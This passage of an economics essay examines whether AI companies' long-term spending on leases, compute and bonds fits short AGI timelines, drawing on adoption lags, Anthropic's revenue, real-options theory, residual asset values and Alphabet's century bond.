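Individual use has spread much further. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts personal or work use of generative AI in the United States at 62% in May 2026. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

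Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure mostly reflects curiosity, and that access matters less than how long people use AI and for what. Their best example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which take longer over hard questions. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

That example can also support a shorter lag. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. OpenAI removed that barrier by redesigning the product, which didn't require any wider social change. A hospital's approval process is harder to change, but some apparently slow adoption comes from awkward software that a determined company can fix.

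The surveys therefore most strongly support a lag of several years between a firm's first use of AI and its use throughout the business. They contain little information about how much the users pay.

### Coding and revenue

Coding should have one of the shortest adoption lags, since the customers are technical and the work is already on a computer. Even there, Patel doubted that more code had led to more useful software, and he asked where the "renaissance of software" was. He cited a study in which experienced developers working on code they knew well felt more productive with AI but were, by his account, about 20% less productive.

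The study tested tools from 2025 or earlier, so it isn't a good guide to what coding tools can do now. It is better evidence that people can adopt a tool eagerly before they know whether it helps. Amodei replied that the gains at Anthropic were unmistakable. In February 2026 he thought coding models made the company 15% to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. By then AI was writing most of Anthropic's code. So by his estimate, even at a company that makes these tools, automating most of the coding made the overall work only modestly faster.

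The economy as a whole shows a similar gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but early and mixed evidence of gains across whole economies.

Revenue suggests a much shorter lag. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annualised rate of roughly $10 billion by the start of 2026, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year. By the end of October the annualised rate was $81 billion, an eightfold rise in ten months, or about twelvefold a year. Growth slowed to 14% in the most recent month, which would compound to nearly fivefold over a year.

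Amodei's forecast of trillions in revenue before 2030 was for the whole industry. Anthropic's annual revenue rate in October plus four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes to about $121 billion a year, though the two companies count sales differently. To reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029, their combined sales would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year. Anthropic has recently grown much faster than that, but Amodei said that no company had ever grown so fast from hundreds of billions of dollars.

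AI revenue can grow rapidly even while adoption across firms is slow, because a small number of heavy users can buy a great deal of AI. But revenue growth doesn't cleanly measure how long adoption lags behind capabilities. Anthropic's models improved during 2026, so customers were partly buying new capabilities and partly adopting older ones.

### Why faster progress could make customers wait

Customers may also delay adopting AI because they expect better systems next year. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait a year. Installing the system now brings immediate benefits but may leave the firm with a system built around an outdated model.

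Suppose installation costs $120,000 and the system earns $100,000 this year. Next year, a system built on the newest model would earn $200,000, but the old one would capture only a fifth of the improvement and earn $120,000. A pilot costs $10,000, earns nothing this year and teaches the firm enough to raise next year's earnings by a tenth. Ignoring interest and anything after the second year, the firm's net gains are:

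| | Next year's best system earns $200,000 | Next year's best system earns $300,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install now | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Run a pilot, then install | $90,000 | $200,000 |
| Wait, then install | $80,000 | $180,000 |

The firm should install the system now if progress is slower, but if progress is faster, it should run a pilot and install next year, even though AI has become more valuable. If the system could use each new model without being rebuilt, installing it now would gain $280,000 in the faster case, and the firm would have no reason to delay.

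Tewari, who works at a venture-capital firm, offers a theory without data from real customers. But his model suggests why sales of pay-as-you-go coding tools could soar while banks keep running pilots. It also implies that when an AI company's chief executive convincingly says a "country of geniuses" is two years away, customers have more reason to avoid an expensive system built around today's model.

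### What would a lag justify?

A sales force is the easiest long-term investment to justify by slow adoption. If a large customer needs a year or more to approve a supplier and train its staff, a company that expects powerful AI in 2028 should start selling to that customer now. The customer's security review and contract may still be useful when a better model arrives. A company that waited for AGI before hiring salespeople would still have to wait for customers' legal departments to approve its contracts, even if it had the best product.

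The same reasoning applies to engineers who help customers use AI. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers, on tasks such as recommending how much pesticide to apply. Narayanan and Kapoor see such work as consistent with AI companies shifting towards building products and encouraging adoption, and away from counting on AGI to remove the obstacles. That may be right, but a company that expected AGI in two years and slow adoption by customers would send the same engineers, so their work is weak evidence about when the company expects AGI.

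A lag helps products less than it helps customer relationships. The product in the funding argument cost $1 billion and needed seven years to repay it. If AGI arrives in three years and customers keep buying the product for two more, which is Amodei's preferred lag, it earns back only $714 million. With a five-year lag, the longest he would consider, it earns $1.14 billion and makes a small profit. Both figures are too high, because some customers would switch to something better as soon as they could.

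The lag also gives a company a reason to buy less compute. Data centres take a year or two to build, so capacity ordered in early 2026 would be ready between early 2027 and early 2028. Amodei's estimates put the trillions in revenue no earlier than 2028. A company that ordered enough compute for trillions in sales might have to pay for it years before the sales came, and Amodei thinks even a short delay could be ruinous.

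Slow adoption answers much of Patel's complaint about compute for serving customers. It is a weaker answer for research compute, because a laboratory's own researchers can use a new model at once. Anthropic uses most of its compute internally. Slow adoption limits spending on that internal compute only indirectly, by delaying the income that pays for it.

Anthropic later signed contracts with payments due by the end of 2030, and its sales must grow quickly this decade to cover them. These contracts fit Amodei's estimate much better than Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of a decades-long lag.

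### Do forecasts of jobs and growth assume the same lag?

A leader who cites slow adoption to explain his spending can't assume rapid adoption when he predicts mass unemployment. The two claims can assume somewhat different lags, but they have to be compatible.

Some people who expect slow adoption apply that assumption consistently. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument by the trading firm Citadel Securities that institutions will adopt AI too slowly for either an explosion in growth or a rapid loss of jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. An AI executive could defend a ten-year sales plan by assuming equally slow adoption, but he could not then consistently warn of a jobs crisis within a few years.

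In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which means between 2026 and 2030. Nine months later, the estimates he gave Patel put the trillions in revenue between 2028 and 2031. These ranges overlap, so an adoption lag of one or two years can fit both, but a five-year lag fits much less well. If the "country of geniuses" arrived in 2028 and companies needed until 2033 to use it widely, his jobs warning would probably be too early.

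He has a partial defence even then. An AI could replace many junior office workers without being as capable as a Nobel Prize winner, so the lag for those jobs could start earlier. Employers can also cut entry-level jobs by not replacing people who leave, which takes less reorganisation than redesigning a whole business. But the early end of his range would have required large job losses by mid-2026, and very few firms in the Census survey reported job cuts from AI at the start of that year.

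Amodei's growth forecast fits his revenue forecast reasonably well. He told Patel that AI might raise economic growth to between 10% and 20% a year, but not to 300%. With world output at about $110 trillion, one year of such growth would add $11 trillion to $22 trillion. Annual AI revenue of $2 trillion would equal 9% to 18% of that, a plausible share for the companies that sell it. Both forecasts assume that businesses adopt AI very quickly. Amodei also worried that growth might reach 50% in Silicon Valley and places connected to it but hardly change elsewhere, which would mean that AI was spreading more slowly in some regions than in others.

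Amodei has been less careful about the lag when forecasting coding. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many companies that used its models. But the forecast, as he restated it, wasn't limited to a few places, so it didn't allow for the time other companies would need to catch up. He also expects demand for software engineers to fall by 90% eventually, without saying when, so nobody can yet test that forecast against the lag he uses to explain his budget.

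## Would capital still be worth owning after AGI?

If customers adopt AGI within a year or two of its arrival, as Amodei expects, most of a 20-year lease signed today will fall after they have adopted it. A company that expects AGI soon should sign such a lease only if it thinks data centres will still earn money in an economy where machines do most of the work.

An asset's residual value after AGI is the share of its normal yearly return that it still earns once AGI exists. Suppose the $1 billion product with the seven-year payback period would normally sell for ten years, and AGI arrives after three. The product has then earned back $429 million, leaving $571 million to recover. Its remaining seven years would normally bring in $1 billion, so it breaks even at a residual value of 57%. Some assets might earn more after AGI than before, which would put their residual value above 100%. Expecting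 AGI soon would be a reason to buy those assets.

### Why AGI could raise the return on capital

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay the economist Philip Trammell wrote with Patel, starts from how tools and workers depend on each other today. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the number of tools grows faster than the number of workers, each tool earns less and wages rise, which helps explain why capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between roughly 20% and 40%. Trammell cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as strong evidence that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

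A simple production function shows how AGI could change this. Let output be

Y = K^0.3 × (L + M)^0.7,

where K is the number of tools, L is the number of human workers, and M is the number of AI workers, each of which can do anything a person can. Competition pays each tool or worker what one more of them would add to output.

| | Tools | People | AI workers | Output | Earnings per tool | Owners' share of income |
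| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Twice the tools, no AGI | 200 | 100 | 0 | 123 | 0.18 | 30% |
| Twice the tools, with AGI | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.30 | 65% |
| Ten times the tools, with AGI | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 93% |

Without AGI, doubling the tools cuts what each one earns by more than a third. With AGI, owners can add AI workers to use the extra tools, so each tool earns the same however many the owners build. Wages don't fall in this example, but human workers' share of income shrinks from 70% to 7%. Trammell expects the owners' share to approach 100%.

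The return on capital could also rise above today's level for a while. If a worker earns $70,000 a year and an AI system that can replace her costs $200,000, its owner earns 35% a year before electricity and wear. If the system's price halves while wages stay the same, the return doubles to 70%.

All this assumes that machines can replace people in every job, which goes further than the definition of AGI used here. Even if AI does nearly all intellectual work, people may still have to lay pipes and care for patients. In that case, Trammell expects the share of spending on AI services to level off or fall, much as water becomes cheap when every landowner in a desert digs a well. Owning compute would then be most profitable while it was scarce, and much less profitable once companies had built plenty of it.

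Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the transition in more detail. In this model, spending on chips and research raises the supply of effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks and supplies more digital workers to do them. Output rises, which makes further investment in AI more affordable and more worthwhile, so growth can accelerate. The model also includes limits on this growth, such as energy constraints and the cost of expanding quickly.

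GATE calculates the investment that a benevolent planner with perfect foresight would choose to maximise the value of everyone's consumption. The planner counts gains to customers as fully as profits, and the model omits competition between companies by design. A huge investment could therefore be right for the world in GATE and still bankrupt the company that made it. GATE also assumes a fixed set of tasks and leaves out shortages of training data. It supports the claim that society should invest heavily if AGI is coming, but a company's decision also depends on how much of the gain it would keep.

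L Rudolf L argues in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that money would buy results more reliably after AGI than it does now, which is a different reason to own capital. Talent has always been hard to buy. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, yet fell far behind it. With AGI, a company could run as many copies of a brilliant AI as it had chips for, which it can't do with a brilliant engineer. A company that expected AGI in 2028 would therefore want plenty of cash and compute that year.

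His essay is mainly about power, however. Money can become more useful for getting things done even if not every investment becomes more profitable. If all of SpaceX's rivals can rent the same AI engineers, none of them gains much advantage from it.

OpenAI gave its own investors a much less confident forecast when it still capped their profits. It warned them that it might be difficult to know what role money would play after AGI, and advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Companies warn investors about many unlikely risks, so this isn't strong evidence of what OpenAI expected, but a company certain that AGI would make capital more valuable would have had no reason to include the warning.

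L Rudolf L thinks money will survive as long as many people and companies trade with each other. However rich the world becomes, it will have a finite amount of everything, and prices help to determine who gets what. This is a good reply to the idea that money will disappear, but an investor can't use it to work out what a share in OpenAI would be worth.

### Who might take the gains?

Better chips are the most immediate threat to a data centre's owner. Trammell cites a 2020 estimate that GPUs, the chips most used for AI, lose 30% of their value a year, compared with the 5% to 10% that economists used to assume for capital in general. At 30% a year, a chip keeps 34% of its value after three years and 17% after five. An owner whose AI system earned 35% a year would keep about 5% after the 30% loss. AGI would probably make chips obsolete faster by helping to design new ones.

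A shortage could delay the loss. If AGI made an hour of chip time several times more valuable and factories needed two years to catch up, an old chip might earn more than it did when new. Chips that a company already owned when AGI arrived could therefore be very profitable for a short time, but chips ordered during the shortage might arrive just as it ended.

Competition is a greater danger to the companies that sell AI than to those that own the machines it runs on. If several companies have AGI, or anyone can download a good enough model, customers won't pay much more than the cost of running it. In October, Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year. At its margin from the first half of 2026, the same work sold at the cost of compute would bring in about $16 billion a year or less. Customers would buy more at the lower price, but Anthropic would have no margin left to pay for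 training.

AI companies may not capture most of the gains from AI. Trammell notes that most of the gains from a new technology have usually gone to the owners of whatever people use alongside it. People who traded goods that could now travel by train, for example, gained more from railways than railway owners did. With AI, most of the gains might go to the owners of power stations, chip factories, or companies in other industries that use AI well.

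Governments could also tax the gains or seize the assets. Trammell argues that a democracy would find redistribution easier after AGI in one respect, because it would no longer need to let people keep their earnings to encourage hard work. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for sharing the gains among everyone. A tax that took half of an asset's earnings would halve its residual value. The product that needed a residual value of 57% to break even would then fall short, even if AGI did it no other harm.

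Owners can move capital to escape a tax, at least when they replace it often. Trammell calculates that if investors earn 5% a year and put all new money into a low-tax country, it will have twice as much capital as a high-tax one in around a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes a year. He therefore thinks that taxing capital will require international cooperation, which may be hard to get.

L Rudolf L doubts that people will choose redistribution on this scale, because large falls in inequality have historically followed wars, revolutions, state collapse and plagues. But today's owners could lose their wealth even if nobody sets out to redistribute it. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes a scenario in which laws and financial arrangements become so complex that some owners could use legal procedures to take others' wealth. A reader commenting on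 Trammell's essay expects AIs to end up owning most capital, because they will understand the new kinds of investment better than people do.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would make all assets worthless. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance that anyone would be alive to collect an asset's income in ten years would be about 60%. This weakens the case for buying a building with cash today more than it weakens the case for leasing one, because rent would be paid only while people survived.

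### Which assets would keep their value?

Nobody has data on what assets earn after AGI. The ranking below is a judgement about their value in the first few years, based on how hard they would be to replace once AGI exists.

| Asset | What could protect its return | What could destroy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power and sites | New chips need electricity, cooling and a grid connection too | Taxes, or rapid construction elsewhere |
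| Chips | A shortage after AGI arrives | Better designs |
| Customer relationships | Contracts, security approvals and stored data | AI purchasing agents that can switch suppliers cheaply |
| Brands | Buyers who can't judge quality for themselves | Cheap and reliable testing |
| Application software | Connections to a customer's other systems | AI that can write a substitute |

A powered site ranks first because its owner can install each new generation of chips there. Owning land alone is not enough. Trammell points out that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and that owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income. A data-centre owner's advantage comes from already having electricity and a building, while a competitor might wait years for both. That advantage will shrink as others build. A site is also the easiest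 asset for a government to tax, because its owner can't move it.

Chips might become less valuable to own than customer relationships over ten years. A chip bought in 2026 will probably be worth almost nothing by 2036, whereas a hospital that spent a year approving a supplier may still be buying from that supplier. But a customer relationship protects a supplier only if switching remains difficult, and an AI that can rewrite software and move data in an afternoon would make switching much easier.

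Brands may keep some value. L Rudolf L suggests that buyers may find it harder to tell which AI is best as capabilities rise, and people who can't judge quality often rely on a name they trust. The case for owning application software is the weakest. If an AGI can reproduce a $1 billion product for $10 million, competitors can profitably sell it for a small fraction of the original price. The original owner may keep some customers but loses most of the value of having written the code.

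This ranking makes Anthropic's longest leases easier to reconcile with a short timeline. If its 20-year agreements are mainly for sites and power, they cover the asset most likely to remain useful. Anthropic doesn't own these sites, but a fixed rent lets it keep part of any rise in their value until the lease ends. The same argument would do almost nothing to justify spending that money on application software with a ten-year payback period.

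### Borrowing before interest rates rise

Debt has to be judged separately because a borrower gains when the market value of its debt falls. In a forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that anyone who expects AGI soon should expect high real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so borrowers must offer lenders higher rates. People who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to save. The three economists developed the argument in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

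Economists often write the real interest rate as

r = ρ + γg + h,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and h is the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no risk of catastrophe, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%. Growth of 15%, in the middle of the range Amodei gave Patel, gives 16%. If growth stays at 2% but people expect a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate is 8%.

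When Chow and colleagues wrote their post, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating it. A company whose leaders believe markets are underestimating it should borrow at a fixed rate for as long as possible, before others come to the same view.

Suppose it sells a 100-year bond for £100 that pays £6 a year. If yields rise from 6% to 10%, investors will pay only about £60 for the bond, since £6 is 10% of £60. The company can buy back its debt for £60, or keep the loan and go on paying £6 a year when a new £100 loan would cost £10. Most of this gain doesn't require a century:

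| Length of a 6% bond | Price if yields rise to 10% |
| --- | --- |
| 3 years | 90 |
| 10 years | 75 |
| 30 years | 62 |
| 100 years | 60 |

Long leases at a fixed rent work much the same way. A landlord who spends $1 billion on a data-centre shell and wants to recover it over 20 years needs about $87 million a year at 6% interest, but $117 million at 10%. A tenant that signed before rates rose would pay about $30 million a year less than a newcomer, though this helps only if the tenant still needs the building.

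The interest-rate argument has weaknesses. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on rates depends on the kind of growth AI brings. People have less reason to save if AI mainly gives them more of what they already buy. But if it promises something new and extremely desirable, such as a treatment for ageing, they might save more to afford it, and interest rates would rise less. Inflation also affects bond prices, because most company bonds pay fixed amounts of money. If AGI raised real rates by four percentage points but cut expected inflation by the same amount, bond prices wouldn't move.

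Higher interest rates also reduce the price of assets whose income comes far in the future. An asset that earns $10 a year forever is worth $200 at 5% interest. If its income triples to $30 but the interest rate rises to 20%, it is worth only $150. AGI could therefore greatly increase what capital earns and still leave investors with a loss if they have to sell.

#### Alphabet's century bond

In February 2026 Alphabet borrowed £1 billion, to be repaid in 2126. It was the first technology company to sell a 100-year bond since the dotcom boom, and investors placed £9.5 billion of bids, according to City AM's *Google's 100-year bond 'plays into' AI bubble fears*. On its face, a 100-year loan looks like a bet on a normal future.

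The distant repayment date matters very little, however. The bond pays 6.125% interest, according to Davis Polk's *Alphabet £5.5 billion debut sterling notes offering*. Discounted at that rate, the £1 billion due in 2126 was worth about £2.6 million when Alphabet sold the bond, and the first 30 years of interest made up 83% of the bond's value. Hassabis's latest public estimate at the time was also still that AGI was five to ten years away.

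A borrower expecting AGI soon might have liked the century bond's terms. Alphabet sold notes due in 2029 at the same time at 4.125%, so borrowing £1 billion for a century cost £20 million a year more, or £60 million over three years. If yields rose to 10% by 2029, the century bond would be worth about £613 million, a gain to Alphabet of £387 million. Ignoring interest on these sums and assuming yields otherwise stay the same, the long loan is the better choice if the chance of such a rise is above about 15%. On Amodei's 50/50 hunch about AGI, the long loan would break even if AGI had a little under a one-in-three chance of raising yields that much.

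Nothing public shows that Alphabet was making this bet. Besides the 100-year bond, it sold sterling bonds due in 2032, 2041 and 2058, as a company might do simply to avoid refinancing everything at once. Pension funds and insurers like very long bonds because they have payments to make decades from now. GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026) adds that a buyer doesn't need to believe Alphabet will exist in 2126, only that someone else will buy the bond later. A credit strategist at HSBC, quoted in TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push*, said it was difficult to predict the AI industry even five years ahead.

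The bond soon lost value, but apparently not because investors had begun to expect AGI. *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure* (Lyon, 2026) reported a fall of more than 7% in five months and attributed it to the Iran war, fears of inflation and doubts about what the largest cloud companies would earn. On 23 July the bond traded below 90 pence per pound of face value for the first time, according to TMTPost's *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成，超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔*. Alphabet's debt had become about £100 million cheaper to buy back, partly because lenders wanted a higher premium for AI companies' debt.

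The century bond is also a small part of Alphabet's fundraising. *Alphabet Anleihe* (2026) puts the company's bond sales for the year to late November at about $85 billion, of which the century bond is less than 2%. It also reports that Alphabet raised about $50 billion in June by selling shares and preferred shares. A company sure that AGI would make its assets far more valuable should prefer to borrow, because lenders receive only their interest while new ordinary shareholders receive part of the gain. Alphabet may have sold shares to protect its credit rating, but if its financing reflects its AGI timeline, the June share sale is better evidence of caution than a bond due in 2126.

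## Does uncertainty about the date justify hedging?

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't want the largest data centre it could get. Amodei talked mostly about the danger of being wrong by a year. Anthropic has to order capacity a year or two before using it. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached an annualised $10 billion. Two more years at that pace would take it to $100 billion and then to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could order compute to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could save the company from bankruptcy.

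His $800 billion case is the least convincing, because a company with sales that large could probably borrow the missing $200 billion, at least for a while. He also mentioned growing fivefold instead of tenfold, and being a year late, which are far worse. The last column of the table shows how long the roughly $249 billion Anthropic had after its November share sales would cover the gap if revenue stayed at the level shown and the company had no other costs.

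| What happens | Revenue at the end of 2027 | Yearly gap | $249 billion lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales fall slightly short | $800 billion | $200 billion | 15 months |
| Sales grow fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion | 4 months |
| Tenfold growth comes a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion | 3 months |

Anthropic's sales since then are a good test of the argument. At October's growth rate of 14% a month, annualised revenue would be about $105 billion at the end of 2026, slightly ahead of the tenfold path, and about $507 billion a year later. So Anthropic could match the optimistic forecast in the first year, grow nearly fivefold in the second, and still be unable to pay for about half of a $1 trillion order.

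### Patel's reply

Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a country of human geniuses. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year would bring substantially more than spending $300 billion. Patel thought it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei agreed there was some gain, but said a company buying that much might go bankrupt before it benefited. He added that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027, and that the geniuses might not arrive until mid-2028.

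Patel then pointed out that even at the late end of Amodei's range, one would want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei answered with a projection for the whole industry, whose capacity he thought was roughly tripling each year. The costs below use his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year.

| Year | Industry capacity | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 10–15 gigawatts | $100–225 billion |
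| 2027 | 30–40 gigawatts | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | About 100 gigawatts | $1–1.5 trillion |
| 2029 | About 300 gigawatts | $3–4.5 trillion |

Amodei said this was exactly what Patel was predicting, but Patel had asked about Anthropic. If the $10 trillion is spread over five years, as Amodei's own $5 trillion was, it comes to $2 trillion a year, and Anthropic would need 44% to 67% of the industry's capacity in 2029. Patel guessed Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028. Amodei said Patel's numbers were too small but wouldn't give better ones.

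The contracts Anthropic has since disclosed average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. At Amodei's price, that would buy 8 to 12 gigawatts, or 3% to 4% of his industry total for 2029. Patel's complaint still holds if we count only signed contracts. But Anthropic can order capacity for 2029 as late as 2027 or 2028, so it hasn't yet had to decide how much to order.

### Why would a confident believer be cautious?

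Amodei was 90% sure that powerful AI would arrive within ten years, but much less sure of the year. Whether an order for compute is profitable depends on that year and on how soon customers start paying.

Suppose that a moderate order leaves a company worth 100 if the revenue arrives on time and 50 if it arrives late. A giant order makes the company worth more if the revenue is on time but bankrupts it otherwise. The giant order is better on average only if its payoff is large enough:

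| Chance that revenue arrives on time | What the giant order must be worth if it does |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 106 |
| 75% | 117 |
| 50% | 150 |
| 25% | 250 |
| 10% | 550 |

For trillions in revenue to arrive by the end of 2027, the geniuses would have had to appear within about a year of the interview, and customers would have had to adopt them within the next. Amodei's estimates imply perhaps a one in ten chance of that. At those odds, the giant order would have to be worth five and a half times as much as the moderate one to be justified, and he doubted that going from $300 billion to $1 trillion would bring a gain that large. For 2029 the chance might be one in two, and the giant order would only have to be worth one and a half times as much. So Amodei had a good answer for 2027, but Patel's objection becomes stronger as 2029 gets closer.

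A rival's giant order also helps Patel, because it reduces what a moderate order is worth if AGI arrives on time.

The table compares averages, but Amodei's standard seems stricter. In 2025 he said of Anthropic, "We think we're going to be okay in almost all worlds", according to The Decoder. A company with that goal would refuse a 10% risk of bankruptcy even if the gamble was favourable on average. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough to benefit from strong growth, though not from the full tenfold rise, and that its high margins were a buffer against buying too much or too little.

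*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the risk as two-sided, since a company that buys too little to serve its users may lose them to competitors.

### Waiting and keeping options open

Amodei's caution is an informal version of economists' theory of real options. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest, expand or stop later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck wrote the standard book on real options in 1994. In Tewari's summary, the main lesson of this literature is that a small expected profit is generally not enough reason to make an investment when the company can't undo it and doesn't know what it will earn.

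Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build, and in a year it will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal probability. Its average value is 120, so building now gains 20 on average. A company that waits a year can choose not to build if the value is 60, which raises its average gain to 40. If the two outcomes were 220 and 20, building now would still gain 20 on average, but waiting would gain 60. More uncertainty therefore makes waiting more attractive, even when the average value stays the same.

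However, a company that waits gives up a year of earnings. In the first version of the example, waiting avoids a loss of 40 half the time, which is worth 20 on average, so the company should build now if the data centre would earn more than 20 during that year. The risk that a rival will take the site is another reason to build sooner. If that happens half the time, waiting gains only 20 on average, the same as building immediately.

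In a close race, the value of waiting may disappear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to deploy AGI. Each state decides when to deploy by comparing what a leader and a follower would get, and although progress is uncertain, the uncertainty doesn't affect the result. Tewari's model omits rivals and borrowing limits, so it probably overstates the value of patience for Anthropic.

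#### Building in stages

A company can also commit in steps. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) argues that investors unsure of the returns will prefer to increase compute tenfold and see what it earns before deciding on the next tenfold increase. If the first step fails, they lose far less than if they had gone straight to a thousandfold increase.

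Anthropic made its largest commitments after it had seen the demand. It announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November.

Staging works less well as the steps get bigger, because the company waits longer to learn from each one. Epoch AI estimates that buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Its rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year.

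This gives a company a good reason to secure sites and power early. Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of debt for five data-centre projects with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The chips for slightly more than one gigawatt took $34.5 billion of debt. Judging by these debts, a company that secured the buildings first and ordered the chips later would commit only about a quarter of the money at the start. A long lease on a building can therefore buy the company a real option on chips. If demand was strong, it could expand much faster than a competitor without a site.

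Not every staged contract gives the buyer a choice, though. Tewari cites work by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who say an option requires a credible right, a limited loss and a later decision. The lenders financing Anthropic's $34.5 billion of chips pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. This protects the lenders, because they always have equipment as collateral, but it gives Anthropic no right to stop after, say, the fifth delivery.

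Fluidstack rents Lake Mariner, one of the five data-centre sites, for Anthropic's use. Its initial lease lasts ten years, with options to extend it twice by five years. A tenant unsure whether the building will be useful in 2040 should prefer this to a 20-year lease, unless the shorter commitment costs much more.

### How much does uncertainty reduce investment?

In GATE, the model of AI and growth from the last section, a planner facing no uncertainty would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. Epoch AI also built a version in which the planner doesn't know how much work AI can eventually do. The planner considers several paths that look identical at first, some of which level off before AI can do everything. As it trains larger models, it rules out the wrong paths and changes its investment.

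Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, gave the planner a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks and a 50% chance that it would stop at 30% of them. They also assumed that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research. Together, these assumptions cut the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The second assumption had little effect by itself, so most of the fall seems to come from uncertainty.

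The remaining 15% would be roughly $16 trillion. The 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta added up to at most $520 billion, about a thirtieth as much (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Potlogea and Ho say they don't fully understand why the gap is so large, and Epoch AI advises against reading GATE's results as precise predictions.

GATE therefore supports the direction of Amodei's argument for hedging, but not the size of the hedge. Its planner is unsure how much AI can automate, whereas Amodei is mainly unsure when the money will come. The planner also can't go bankrupt, which was Amodei's main worry.

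### A ten-year project

A company that is unsure when AGI will arrive can respond by buying less compute. Critics are more puzzled by spending on projects that need many ordinary years to pay off. Defenders call these projects hedges because they pay off mainly if AGI comes late.

Take a project that costs 100 and earns 20 at the end of each year for ten years. Discounted at 8% a year, the income is worth

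20/1.08 + 20/1.08² + … + 20/1.08¹⁰ ≈ 134,

so in a world without AGI the project is a good investment, with a return of about 15% a year.

Now suppose that AGI arrives with a 20% chance each year and that the project earns nothing afterwards. The chance of AGI is then 49% within three years and 89% within ten, which is very close to what Amodei told Patel about powerful AI. The project earns its income in year *t* only if AGI hasn't arrived, which has probability 0.8^*t*. Its value falls to

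20 × (0.8/1.08) + 20 × (0.8/1.08)² + … + 20 × (0.8/1.08)¹⁰ ≈ 54.

The company would lose 46 on average. A 20% yearly chance of losing all further income has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 8% to 35% (1.08/0.8 = 1.35), and few ordinary projects earn that much a year.

If the project instead keeps a share *v* of its yearly income after AGI, it is worth 54 + 80*v*. It breaks even when *v* is about 57%. (The seven-year product in the last section needed the same residual value, but only by coincidence.)

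| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance within ten years | Value if nothing is earned after AGI | Residual value needed | Or yearly income needed without any |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 106 | None | 19 |
| 10% | 65% | 84 | 32% | 24 |
| 20% | 89% | 54 | 57% | 37 |
| 30% | 97% | 36 | 65% | 55 |
| 40% | 99% | 25 | 69% | 80 |

The project is justified without further assumptions if the yearly chance of AGI is below about 6%, or just under one in two over the ten years. Someone with a 2040s timeline can treat it as a normal investment. At 20% a year, someone defending the project has to argue either that the asset keeps much of its value after AGI arrives, or that it earns nearly twice as much as an ordinary project until then. A smaller increase in income also reduces the residual value needed, to 32% with income of 25 a year and to 15% with 30 a year.

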